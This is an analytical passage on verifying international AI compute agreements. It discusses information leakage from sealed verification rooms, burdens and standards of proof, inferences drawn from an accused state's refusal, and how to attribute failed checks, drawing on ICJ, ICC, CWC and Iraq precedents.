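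Inspectors could also leak secrets from memory. Nobody can memorise 20 billion weights, but a good engineer might remember a training method that fits into one sentence and could save a competitor months of work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that people remember what they see, while programmers can write code that doesn't store it. Confidentiality agreements help only as long as somebody can enforce them. AMC (2026), from a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, discusses inspectors' pay and a seven-year limit on employment at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as staffing problems for a future AI inspectorate. A similar limit for AI inspectors would regularly send people who had recently learned secret methods to look for other jobs, probably in the AI industry.

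In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the coalition's technical body passes all the information it receives or generates to the United States and China. This would help both countries check the body's conclusions, but an accused state would have to assume that anything a neutral expert wrote down would reach its rival. The state's secrets would be much safer if the expert could confirm that the sealed room was working properly without seeing the evidence inside.

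Inspectors could divide the roles as in the search of the Yinhe, which a third country led while the accuser's experts watched. At a data centre, experts from a third country could enter the secure area while the rival's experts watch the walls and the outgoing link.

### How short answers add up

Even a perfect evaluation room reveals something, because its verdict is information. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proves a lower limit on this for tests of whether a person or a machine wrote a text. If every honest text passes and a fraction α of the false ones do too, the evidence must give the verifier at least

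1 − h(α/2) bits,

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) measures how uncertain a yes-or-no result is. For α = 5.8%, the minimum is about 0.81 bits, and a simple pass or fail can give away at most 1 bit. The mathematics of testing is similar for an accused state, which wants the verifier to have this particular bit. The danger lies in further bits that it didn't agree to release.

One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but the answers to 20 well-chosen questions can pick out a single item from more than a million. Suppose the verifier may ask whether the site's largest training run used more computation than an amount the verifier chooses. If it already knows that the run used between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, ten answers are enough to find the size to within about 1%. If it may ask whether the weapons laboratory was working during a particular hour, 1,440 answers give it the laboratory's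 hour-by-hour timetable for the 60 days.

How much the verifier learns depends more on how predictable the answers are than on how many there are. If an honest owner passes 99.9% of checks, each result reveals about 0.011 bits on average, and 228 results reveal 2.6 bits. The parties should choose questions that an innocent state would almost always answer the same way. They should also agree on the questions before the accusation, limit how often the verifier may ask them and require both sides to approve any new software for the room. This conflicts with one of Cankaya's aims, letting verifiers re-examine old records later with better software.

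Fixed answers limit what an inspector can learn from each reply, but not from many replies combined. Cankaya describes an AI auditor that reads private files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most 2 bits, but a thousand replies could carry 2,000. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) presents a system that makes every disclosure open to audit. The system does not limit total disclosure, and the paper, in discussing a related system, describes disclosure across repeated reviews as an open issue.

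A hostile computer in the room could also send the verifier a message by deliberately giving a wrong verdict, so that the comparison fails and no result comes out. The verifier would know what the failure means. Cankaya says that each deliberate fault can leak one bit, and proposes that the parties agree on a tolerable number of faults and investigate if the system exceeds it.

The limit has to be strict, because the choice of which check fails can also carry information. Suppose the parties tolerate three faults in 228 checks and the verifier sees the result of each check. A hostile computer could choose among almost two million patterns of failure, and so send about 21 bits. That is far too little to leak a model with 20 billion weights, which takes up some 320 billion bits, but enough to identify one weapon design on a list that both the computer and the verifier hold. If the room released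 a single verdict for all 228 checks, the computer could send only one bit. The verifier would then know less about what had gone wrong, and an innocent state with a faulty disk might have to reveal more in the investigation that followed.

### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley wants the parties to deal with all such leaks before they agree to any monitoring. The signal showing compliance must be separable from the secrets around it, a requirement he calls filterability. The inspected state must also be able to check for itself what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they happen to see. He builds on Vaynman's idea that a state needs demonstrable control over the information others collect about it.

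In practice, a technical body would first describe the attacker it has in mind and state what each monitoring method could reveal to that attacker beyond the answer. It would then test the methods with repeated questions and in combination with other data, and limit how long anyone may store the results. Daley cites recent research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He says this shows that such leakage can be measured, but doesn't establish filterability for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state. In his view, whether monitoring large AI clusters could meet the requirement is still conjecture.

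The methods differ in how close they come to letting inspectors check without learning secrets. With managed access, the host chooses what to cover but can't check what an inspector remembers. The warhead comparison comes closest because the secret measurement never exists in a form that anyone could copy, but so far the method can only compare objects. Inspectors could use the sealed room to answer many more kinds of question, and the owner would see every message that leaves it, but the secrets would be within reach of a hostile machine.

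None of these safeguards controls what the rival already knows. An intelligence agency could learn more from even a verdict that no banned training took place in the classified hall by combining it with satellite images, power data and the laboratory's job advertisements. Daley accepts that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable. Before the inspection, the accused state would have to judge how much its rival could work out from a clean result, and whether being cleared is worth revealing that much.

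## Who must prove what, and to what standard

An innocent state can accept every available check and still lose the dispute if any remaining doubt counts against it. The parties therefore need to decide who must supply evidence, how strong it must be, and who loses if it is too weak.

### Two duties with one name

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two things. The burden of production is the duty to put evidence forward. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the question open. Both burdens can fall on the same side or be split between the two.

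Suppose the verifier initially puts the chance of guilt at 30%, and the accused state then passes the test from the earlier example, which lowers that chance to about 8%. If the accuser has to show that guilt is more likely than not, the accused state wins easily. But the same evidence is not enough if the accused state has to show its innocence with 95% certainty, because the verifier is only about 92% sure of it.

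Compute accounting puts the burden of production on a site's owner, because only the owner has the records. But it doesn't settle who loses if 7% of the site's work remains unexplained. Baker and colleagues separate verification from enforcement, as the nuclear system does. The IAEA checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. A verifier of AI agreements could likewise report the unexplained 7% and leave the consequences to governments, which would need their own rule for dealing with doubt.

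### From suspicion to near certainty

Legal systems use a range of standards for how strong evidence must be. From weakest to strongest, the usual ones are:

- Reasonable suspicion: specific facts justify a closer look.
- Reasonable grounds to believe: the evidence would lead a sensible person to believe the charge, although it may still turn out to be wrong.
- Balance of probabilities: the charge is more likely true than false.
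- Clear and convincing evidence: the charge is much more likely true than false. Some writers put this at about 75%.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: no sensible alternative explanation remains. Many people would put this at 90 or 95%, though courts usually refuse to give a number.

International bodies have applied standards from both ends of this range to states. In 2020, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the organisation's secretariat had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. The International Court of Justice, which hears cases between states, has required "fully conclusive" evidence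 for charges of exceptional gravity.

Courts also raise the standard of proof as a case moves forward. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, judges need reasonable grounds to believe the charge before they issue an arrest warrant, substantial grounds before they send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt before they convict. An AI agreement could similarly require little evidence to question a state, more to inspect it, and much more to find it in violation.

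### Raising a defence without having to prove it

The ICC's rules also separate the duty to raise a point from the duty to prove it. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires the prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and forbids judges to shift that burden to the defendant. Under Rule 79 of the court's procedural rules, a defendant who intends to rely on an alibi must tell the prosecutor and the judges. The prosecutor can then investigate the alibi, but the defendant doesn't have to prove it.

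Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, applies this distinction to digital evidence. Because AI can now fabricate convincing videos, a defendant can try to dismiss a genuine one by saying that it might be fake. This costs almost nothing to say, while a forensic examination may be slow and expensive. Dashti proposes three stages:

1. The side that offers the video explains where it came from and how investigators preserved it.
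2. The side that objects gives a concrete reason for doubt, such as inconsistent metadata or a missing original file. It doesn't have to show that the video is fake.
3. The judges examine the video as closely as its importance and the seriousness of the doubt require.

If the objection is too vague, the judges skip the closer examination, but the prosecution still has to persuade them that the video is reliable. Dashti warns that requiring a defendant to produce expert evidence before the court will consider the objection would come close to shifting the burden of proof to the defendant, which is forbidden. The alibi rule is already in force, but the three stages are only a proposal, and no ICC chamber has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind.

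In the imagined case, the accused state's defence is that its chips were busy with inference and classified simulations. A duty to raise this defence would require the state to say promptly which chips did which work and when, so that the verifier could test it. Otherwise, the state could give a new explanation each time the old one failed, and the verifier would never finish.

The comparison with a criminal trial has limits. The Rome Statute protects individuals who could go to prison and whose prosecutor has far greater resources than they do. An accused government holds most of the evidence and joined the agreement voluntarily, so the parties can fairly ask more of it than a court asks of a defendant.

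### If the accuser has to prove guilt

Some would leave both burdens with the accuser, for three reasons. Accusations are easy to make, so accusers should have good grounds for them. A mistaken finding can lead to sanctions or even war. States also usually keep their arms control agreements, so a randomly chosen state is probably innocent. These reasons seem to imply that any doubt should benefit the accused.

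Revill and colleagues support the third premise, since they describe significant cases of outright violation as rare. But accusers don't choose their targets at random. Suppose one of an agreement's 100 parties violates it, and rivals accuse that party and two innocent ones. A third of the accusations are then correct, even though only 1% of the parties are guilty. So the rarity of violations is a weak reason to dismiss an accusation with specific grounds, though it is a good reason not to suspect every party.

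The best objection to putting the burden of proof on the accuser is that the accuser cannot get the evidence. It sees little from outside, and the accused state controls the logs, the stored traffic and the engineers. If that state has no duty to produce anything, a guilty government can wait for the case to collapse. The accuser may also have evidence that it can't show without revealing how its intelligence services work.

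This rule isn't ideal for an innocent state either. The state would avoid a guilty finding without being cleared, so a rival that still suspected it of cheating might leave the agreement or start a secret training run of its own.

Dashti partly addresses the problem of access by proposing that judges demand less detail from an objector when the other side controls the relevant files. An accuser could similarly pass a first stage with what it can observe from outside, such as 60 days of heavy power use at a named site. It would then need a way to obtain the rest of the evidence.

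### If the accused has to prove innocence

Under the opposite rule, the accused state loses when doubt remains. Supporters argue that this state controls the site and knows what its chips did, so it can investigate the charge far more easily than its rival can. It has also promised to obey the limit and let others check. They conclude that the rule is right if a missed violation would be worse than a mistaken penalty.

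The Security Council put a duty of this kind on Iraq in November 2002, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) gives the full text. The resolution declared that Iraq was already in breach of its disarmament duties and offered it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit an "accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes, as well as any chemical, biological and nuclear work that it said was unrelated to weapons.

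Under the resolution, false statements or omissions in the declaration "and" a failure to cooperate fully would be a further breach. On a strict reading, a breach required both. The UN's summary mentioned only the false statement or omission, so a reader might conclude that an incomplete declaration was enough. The difference could determine whether a state that cooperates fully but has lost its records is in breach.

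Iraq submitted its declaration on 7 December. Twelve days later, the inspectors told the Council that it contained little new information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. In early 2003, the United States and Britain circulated a draft resolution, published by CBS News, that stated as fact that the declaration contained false statements and omissions. Its sponsors never put it to a vote. The search after the invasion showed that Iraq could not have declared the stockpiles its accusers expected, because it no longer had them.

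The resolution also left open who would judge Iraq's answer. China and Russia stressed that only the two inspecting bodies had the authority to report violations. The United States said the text did not prevent any state from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions. An accused state could therefore satisfy the inspectors and still face an accuser that had reserved the right to judge the answer itself.

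Resolution 1441 is a weaker precedent than it looks. Iraq had lost a war, accepted disarmament as a condition of the ceasefire and hidden weapons programmes for years. These facts gave the Security Council good reason to distrust Iraq, but they wouldn't apply to a state suspected only because it had a busy data centre.

A strong objection to making this the general rule is that a rival could use accusations to collect secrets, if an accusation alone obliged a state to open its records. A rival curious about the weapons laboratory would gain something from the inspection even if it knew the charge was false. The rule would also require the accused state to prove a negative, because an accuser could always allege a secret site, and no state can fully disprove that charge.

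Article VII of the 2025 draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues contains a narrower version of the rule. If the coalition's technical body concludes that existing methods can't give "sufficient assurance" that chips are free of prohibited work, their owner must switch them off. Inspectors or approved equipment must then keep checking that they stay off. The owner therefore bears the risk of doubt, even without a finding of guilt.

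This is a reasonable precaution for the future because idle chips can't train anything, but it can't settle what the chips did during the 60 days in dispute. It could also harm an innocent owner. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, the 10,000-chip site would lose $480,000 worth of computing a day, and a weapons laboratory might regard a shutdown as damage to national defence. The draft doesn't specify how much assurance is sufficient. The owner could lose its chips because verification technology is immature, even if its own conduct isn't suspicious.

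Scher and colleagues expect more sensitive sites to have more automated checks and less access for foreigners, which might help a laboratory avoid a shutdown. The United States and China would also be protected by their power to veto the technical body's decisions. Other states would have no veto, so the same doubt could close a data centre in Brazil but not one in Nevada.

Article II also presumes a motive by treating any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. The accuser still has to show that the run took place, but not why. A company that exceeded the limit while building a translation model would fall under the presumption, and the draft provides no procedure for rebutting it.

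### Moving the burden in stages

A third approach divides the work between the two sides:

1. The accuser names the site and the period, and gives the specific grounds for its suspicion.
2. The accused state preserves its records, explains what the chips were doing and offers a check that can answer the charge without exposing its secrets.
3. If the state passes, the accuser drops the charge or produces new evidence that the check didn't cover.

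Under this approach, the accuser keeps the burden of persuasion throughout. The burden of production, or the duty to supply evidence, moves to the accused state once the accuser has given its grounds, and returns to the accuser if the state passes a check. The argument for this approach assumes that each side should supply the evidence it can obtain most easily, that a state shouldn't have to reveal anything until there is a reason to ask, and that passing a good test should improve the state's position.

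Dashti's distinction between vague and specific objections is useful in the third stage. A rival that answers a clean result by saying all digital records can be forged has raised no new point. If it could show that a network tap was offline for six days, or that the owner's plan omitted one of the site's power lines, it would have given a concrete reason to look again.

The closest existing law to this approach is Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. A state asked for clarification has 10 days to provide enough information to answer the concern and explain how the information answers it. A state that wants a challenge inspection must give all the appropriate information behind its suspicion and must not make unfounded requests.

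Once an inspection begins, the inspected state has "the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". Even when it uses managed access, it must try to agree with the inspectors on how to establish the facts. These are duties to produce evidence and to cooperate. Article IX doesn't say that a state has broken the convention if it makes every reasonable effort and still leaves doubt.

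The American rules that carry out the convention pass part of this duty on to companies. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures* give a company five working days to answer an official request for information. The notice of a challenge inspection must include all appropriate evidence or reasons that the accusing state has given. A company has four hours to consent, and if it refuses, the government seeks a warrant. An inspection normally lasts no more than 84 hours, which would be long enough for the 14-hour replay of inference described earlier.

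Article IX also protects against abuse, though not very strongly. The organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so only obvious abuse is likely to be stopped. Afterwards the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay part of the cost. That might discourage a careless accuser, but a rival hoping to learn how a weapons laboratory works would probably be willing to pay.

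The draft AI agreement has the opposite default. It allows challenge inspections on "credible information", but the coalition's Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. That council initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This veto protects both states very well from abusive accusations, but it makes the draft very weak against genuine violations by either of them. Other countries would have less protection from abusive accusations, though the draft limits inspections in any one country to 20 a year, which also limits what a rival could learn by accusing it repeatedly.

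In 1995, Gualtieri and colleagues considered strengthening the nuclear inspection system by moving it in the other direction. Their options included letting states invoke inspections themselves and introducing special inspections that the host couldn't refuse.

Deadlines matter more for computing than for chemistry. During the convention's 10-day reply period, the imagined site could do about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for more than three banned runs. Scher and colleagues would require an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days, but the site could still complete one banned run in five days. The accused state should therefore preserve its records and accept temporary monitoring as soon as it is accused, before anyone has judged its explanation.

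A more serious objection to the staged approach is that its second stage needs a check that protects secrets and is hard for a guilty state to pass. The sealed evaluation room would be one, but it doesn't exist yet. Without such a check, either the accuser couldn't get evidence or the accused state would have to reveal everything. If the check were weak, a guilty state could pass it and then insist that its rival find new evidence or drop the accusation.

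The earlier example of 1,000 accusations, 300 of them correct, shows what a reasonably good test could achieve. The table uses the same test, which 98% of innocent states and 20% of guilty ones pass. It assumes that each accused state is 30% likely to be guilty based on outside evidence, and that no state takes the test unless it has to.

| Rule | Guilty states found in violation | Innocent states found in violation |
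| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuser must prove guilt to 90%; no duty to take the test | 0 of 300 | 0 of 700 |
| Accused must take the test and prove innocence to 95% | 300 of 300 | 700 of 700 |
| Accused must take the test; accuser must prove guilt to 90% | 240 of 300 | 14 of 700 |

The middle rule finds against even innocent states that pass the test, because a state that passes still has an 8% probability of guilt and the rule allows at most 5%. If the rule required only 90% certainty of innocence, it would produce the same findings as the last rule. The choice of standard can therefore matter as much as the choice of who bears the burden. The staged rule would still have the advantage of requiring specific grounds before any state has to take the test.

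### How much suspicion justifies which response

The cost of each kind of mistake gives a way to choose the standard. Let p be the probability that the accused state is guilty, C1 the cost of punishing an innocent state, and C2 the cost of missing a violation. If governments act, their expected loss from a mistake is (1 − p) × C1. If they do nothing, it is p × C2. They should therefore act when

p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1,

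which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Suppose missing the violation would do 100 units of harm. A mild response, such as replaying an additional sample of the site's work, might do an innocent state 5 units of harm through delay and exposure. The threshold is then 5 / (5 + 100), or about 5%. If a severe response, such as a military strike on the data centre, would do 1,900 units of harm when the state is innocent, including the risk of a war, the threshold is 1,900 / (1,900 + 100), or 95%.

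| Response | Cost if the state is innocent (C1) | Suspicion needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay of another sample | 5 | 5% |
| Chips switched off for two months | 25 | 20% |
| Economic sanctions | 100 | 50% |
| Military strike | 1,900 | 95% |

These figures are invented, but they show why different responses need different standards of proof. At the original 30% suspicion, governments could justify another replay or a temporary shutdown, but not sanctions. If the state passes one test, suspicion falls to 8%, and governments could justify only the replay. If it passes a second, independent test, suspicion falls below 2%, and governments should take no action. If the state fails the first test, suspicion rises to about 94%, which is high enough to justify sanctions but slightly too low to justify a strike.

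The formula gives the right threshold only if the harms are counted correctly. C2 should include only the harm that the response would prevent, minus the harm the response does even when the state is guilty. Sanctions can't undo a finished training run, though they may deter the next one. The accuser may also ignore harm to its rival. If mistaken sanctions would do 20 units of harm to the accuser and 80 to the accused state, an accuser that counted only its own losses would act when the probability of guilt reached about 17%, instead of 50%. This is a good reason for the parties to agree on thresholds before they know who will be accusing whom.

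The disagreement about C2 is deeper, because the gravity of the alleged violation, which Revill and colleagues include among the factors that affect judgements of non-compliance, can either raise or lower the standard of proof. The International Court of Justice requires stronger evidence for grave charges because a mistaken finding would do great harm, whereas under the formula weaker evidence is enough when a missed violation would be disastrous.

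Scher and colleagues fear human extinction, so they would put C2 very high. Raising it from 100 units to 100,000 would lower the threshold for a strike from 95% to about 1.9%. An innocent state that had passed one test but still had an 8% probability of guilt would remain a target. However, a single run slightly over the limit would be much less likely to produce superintelligence than a long secret programme, and a strike on a nuclear power could also be catastrophic. Both points raise the threshold. Even so, two governments could accept the same evidence and disagree about what it justifies, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

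The draft uses similar wording for two thresholds that should be far apart. It requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for what it calls protective actions, which range from sabotage by hackers to military attacks. It limits these actions to what is necessary and proportionate, treats them as a last resort and normally expects sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first. But a single state could begin one without the approval of the Executive Council, which would review it only afterwards. Evidence that makes a violation 30% likely might well count as credible. On the figures above, it would justify an inspection but fall far short of justifying an attack.

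## When the accused refuses or the findings stay unclear

Some accused states will refuse a check, and some checks will produce results that nobody can explain. Judges draw an adverse inference when they treat a refusal to disclose as evidence against the refusing party. Two rulings of the International Court of Justice show how cautious judges have been about doing this to states.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

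On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu. The explosions badly damaged both ships and killed crew members. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 recently laid mines there. Britain suggested that Albania had laid them, and then that two Yugoslav warships had done so with Albania's help. The International Court of Justice (1949) found too little evidence for either claim. That left Britain's argument that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them, and should have warned the ships.

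Britain could hardly prove what Albania knew, because the evidence was in Albania. The judges held that a state's control of its territory doesn't show that it knew of an unlawful act there, and doesn't shift the burden of proof. But because the victim often can't obtain direct proof, they said it should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", provided the inferences leave no reasonable doubt. The state in control can't simply reply that it knows nothing, and may have to explain what happened and how it tried to find out.

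Several facts counted against Albania. It watched the channel closely, and its coastal guns had fired towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. In January 1949, the court's experts tested what a lookout could have noticed from Albania's post at a monastery. On a moonless night, they heard a small, unlit motor ship at 1,800 metres and could see it up to about 1,900 metres away. Albania had also protested against the British minesweeping but not the mines, and had opened no inquiry. The judges held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

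Judge Zoričić disagreed. He argued that an inexperienced new government might react oddly for innocent reasons, and that nobody knew when the mines were laid or what the weather was like. The second point is serious because the experts had assumed normal weather.

Britain also withheld evidence in the same case. Albania claimed that the warships had come to intimidate it and to study its coastal defences. One commander's report referred to secret orders labelled XCU, and the court asked to see them. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The refusal did not change the conclusions the judges drew from the events themselves. The ships had sailed in line, with their guns in the normal position, and took no hostile action even after two of them hit mines. The judges found, by 14 votes to 2, that the voyage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

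A weapons laboratory that wants to keep its simulations secret might cite this part of the ruling, but the judges could assess the British voyage from events that other people had seen. If the laboratory's own records are the only evidence of what its chips did, withholding them leaves much less evidence to judge by.

The first part of the ruling is a warning to governments that say they knew nothing of a private company's training run. A government that closely monitors its large clusters is in much the same position as Albania was with its lookouts. If the government is innocent, promptly opening an inquiry and publishing what the inquiry covered would help it avoid Albania's mistake.

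The ruling also limits what an accuser may do when the accused refuses. Britain had swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. The judges unanimously held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, although they relied on what it had found. They feared that only the most powerful states would in practice be able to use a right to seize evidence abroad.

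### Serbia's blacked-out minutes

The second ruling came in 2007. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) describes the case as the first in which one country sued another under the Genocide Convention. Bosnia accused Serbia of responsibility for genocide during the war of 1992 to 1995. Bosnia wanted to see the complete minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, the body in charge of the Yugoslav army. Serbia had supplied copies with some passages blacked out.

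The majority did not order Serbia to produce the full text, noting that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the international tribunal trying individuals for crimes in the Yugoslav wars. The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007) found that Serbia had broken its duties to prevent genocide at Srebrenica and to cooperate fully with the tribunal, but did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide itself.

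The court's vice-president thought the evidence of Serbia's involvement was already overwhelming. Al-Khasawneh (2007), in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*, argued that the court should have required the unedited documents and, if Serbia failed to provide them, drawn inferences more freely. He has a good point about demanding the documents first. Because the court never ordered Serbia to hand over the full text, nobody learned whether it would have defied such an order, and open defiance would have been stronger evidence than blacked-out passages.

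It is hard to tell whether the missing passages would have changed the result. Balkan Witness, a website that collects articles on the wars, lists one article accusing the tribunal of concealing council documents and another reporting that papers later published in Montenegro contain hints that the ruling may have been wrong. The second article is weak evidence, but the dispute shows how a ruling can lose authority when the judges have not seen the main documents.

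### How much a refusal reveals

A refusal is evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty states refuse more often than innocent ones. Suppose the verifier starts with a 30% suspicion and guilty states refuse 95% of the time. If the only available inspection would expose military secrets, many innocent states will refuse too, perhaps 40% of them. A refusal then raises the suspicion to

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.285 / 0.565 ≈ 50%.

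Now suppose the parties have built the sealed evaluation room, which releases only a verdict. If just 5% of innocent states refuse this safer check, a refusal raises the suspicion to

0.285 / (0.285 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.320 ≈ 89%.

The table applies the same formula to 1,000 accusations, of which 700 are mistaken.

| Share of innocent states that refuse | Innocent states that refuse | Suspicion after a refusal |
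| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 280 | 50% |
| 20% | 140 | 67% |
| 10% | 70 | 80% |
| 5% | 35 | 89% |
| 1% | 7 | 98% |

Safer checks help innocent states as a group. When the share of innocent states that refuse falls from 40% to 5%, another 245 take the check and can clear themselves. The 35 that still refuse are worse off, because they now look almost certainly guilty.

The results depend heavily on guesses about how states behave. Under the invented figures used earlier, sanctions required a suspicion of at least 50%. If 40% of innocent states refuse, suspicion after a refusal just reaches 50%, but if 45% refuse, it stays below that.

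Guilty states may also start agreeing to tests once refusing becomes so damaging. In the earlier example, a guilty state had a 20% chance of passing, and failing raised suspicion to about 94%, only slightly above the 89% for refusing. It therefore had little to lose by taking the test. If half of the guilty states agreed to it, suspicion would be 81% for a state that refused and 18% for one that had agreed but not yet been tested. The verifier should therefore give only limited credit for agreeing to a test and wait for the result.

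### Whether refusing a harmless check amounts to a confession

An innocent state might refuse a check even if the check reveals only whether the state complied. It might not believe the check is harmless, or it might object for some other reason.

The accused state may distrust the verification equipment. Cankaya considers a worst case in which the verifier is a hostile state trying to steal weights, code and data. He notes that an attacker could practise in secret on copies of the equipment and use only the attacks that worked. The accused state therefore can't be sure that a room is safe, even if the room has passed every public test.

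The accused state may object on principle. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China a veto, and a country without one might refuse to accept an unequal rule even though it had not used its chips for prohibited training.

The accused state may also worry that opening its weapons laboratory to answer a weak charge might encourage its rival to make another. Finally, a government may not know whether it is innocent, because a company or one of its own agencies could have carried out the run without telling it. It might then refuse so that it has time to investigate.

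Guilty states can give all these reasons too, so stating them after an accusation proves little. Earlier conduct is better evidence. An objection to the room's design is much more credible if the state raised it years before the dispute. If the state submitted its records for examination in the room every month and stopped the week after an accusation, distrust of the equipment is a poor explanation for stopping.

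A state that refuses the room can still offer another check that is just as hard to fool. Suppose 80% of innocent states that refuse make such an offer, but only 10% of guilty ones do. The offer would reduce suspicion from 89% to about 50%. If the state then passed a check as good as the earlier test, suspicion would fall to 17%. The percentages are guesses, but they show why a verifier shouldn't treat a refusal that comes with a serious alternative the same as a flat refusal.

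An agreement could also avoid the question of what a refusal reveals. Baker and colleagues mention two options. The parties could presume that a state that won't cooperate has broken the main rule, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or they could make the refusal a violation in its own right. The second option seems fairer to an innocent state, which would be penalized for breaking a promise to cooperate but not declared to have trained a banned model. The 2007 judgment made a similar distinction when it found that Serbia had failed to cooperate but not that it had committed genocide. But a guilty state would gladly accept a small penalty for refusing, so the penalty would have to include measures that stop further training.

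### A failed check with no explanation

A state may also accept the check and get a result that nobody can explain. Suppose inspectors open one of the imagined site's records and find that it doesn't match the hash the verifier holds. As with a failed replay, the cause may be cheating, faulty hardware or a software error, and inspectors can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

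He sees a danger in both directions. If the verifier treats every fault as cheating, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. If a cheat can pass off its failures as malfunctions, it has less reason to fear detection. Cankaya relies on a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a party that wants to stay hidden won't cheat if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

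Suppose a state gains 30 units by cheating, has a 95% chance of being detected and loses 100 units if it is. Its average loss is then 95 units, which exceeds the gain. If the state could escape the loss for 70% of detected violations by blaming a malfunction, its average loss would fall to 28.5 units and cheating would become worthwhile.

Inspectors can often narrow down the cause of a mismatch. If a file doesn't match its hash, the owner can resolve the problem by finding a backup that does. If the file matches but a replay of the recorded work gives a different result, inspectors can repeat the replay on other machines with independently written software. This should rule out random faults and errors in a single program. A false record should keep failing, but so should an honest record with a wrong setting until the owner finds the mistake.

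Some excuses are also much less believable than others. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors. The higher rate was up to about 30 errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At that rate, the chance of even one such error in the earlier sample of 228 chip-hours is about 1 in 150,000. The studies date from 2011 and 2015, and AI chips may be less reliable than the devices they covered, but a lost file or a software error is still a far more plausible explanation than a random memory error.

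The number of failures also helps the verifier distinguish ordinary faults from falsification. Assume, as before, that ordinary faults spoil one recorded interval in a thousand, while a guilty owner has falsified 2% of them. The verifier checks 228 intervals and initially puts the chance of guilt at 30%.

| Failed checks out of 228 | Suspicion afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 69% |
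| 3 | 98% |

A single failure lowers the suspicion, because a guilty owner would typically have failed four or five checks. But the table is reliable only if the fault rate is right and the faults are independent. If ordinary faults affected one interval in a hundred, an innocent owner would expect about two failures, and three would be only weak evidence of guilt. Faults may also not be independent, since one broken disk could ruin dozens of intervals at once. These problems are a strong reason to measure the fault rate before any dispute, as Cankaya recommends.

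He also wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of steps, each with more disclosure and closer investigation than the last. The series would end in a finding of either technical error or malice. He doesn't specify the steps, and asks what AI inspectors could learn from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

### Steps between a question and a penalty

Baker and colleagues offer a possible answer. They list five responses to unclear findings, which become progressively harsher:

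1. Clarification. The verifier asks the accused state to explain the finding. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle such questions, as in earlier arms control.
2. Focused investigation. The verifier checks more chips, records or employees in the area under suspicion. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear site's inventory taken again, which is slow and expensive.
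3. More intrusive checks. The tests release more than a yes or no, and more people may examine the evidence. The first would be the owner's own employees, and the last might be the verifier's experts reading the owner's code.
4. Precautionary pause. The owner switches off some or all of its chips while the investigation continues.
5. Partial penalties. Other states impose part of the normal penalty, or impose it with some probability.

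The first two steps carry little risk for an innocent state, and the second gives every owner a good reason to keep its records in order. The third is much more dangerous. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm or a small amount of data. Starting with the owner's employees makes sense because they may already know the secret, but a rival would want to be sure they could speak freely.

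Like the shutdown rule in the draft agreement, a pause guards against future runs but can't show what happened earlier. It would cost the imagined site about $14 million a month, and scientists and customers would lose access to the chips, so it should have an end date that the verifier can postpone only for a stated reason.

Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties because a state might commit one large violation through many small, unclear ones. If the full penalty is 100 units and each incident leaves a 10% suspicion, each incident would bring a penalty of 10 units, and ten would add up to the full penalty. But an innocent state with ten disk failures would receive the same penalty. It would be fairer to assess the incidents together and compare their number with the fault rate measured in tests. If ten failures were normal for a site of that size, the state should have to buy better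 disks but face no penalty.

### The clock in the draft agreement

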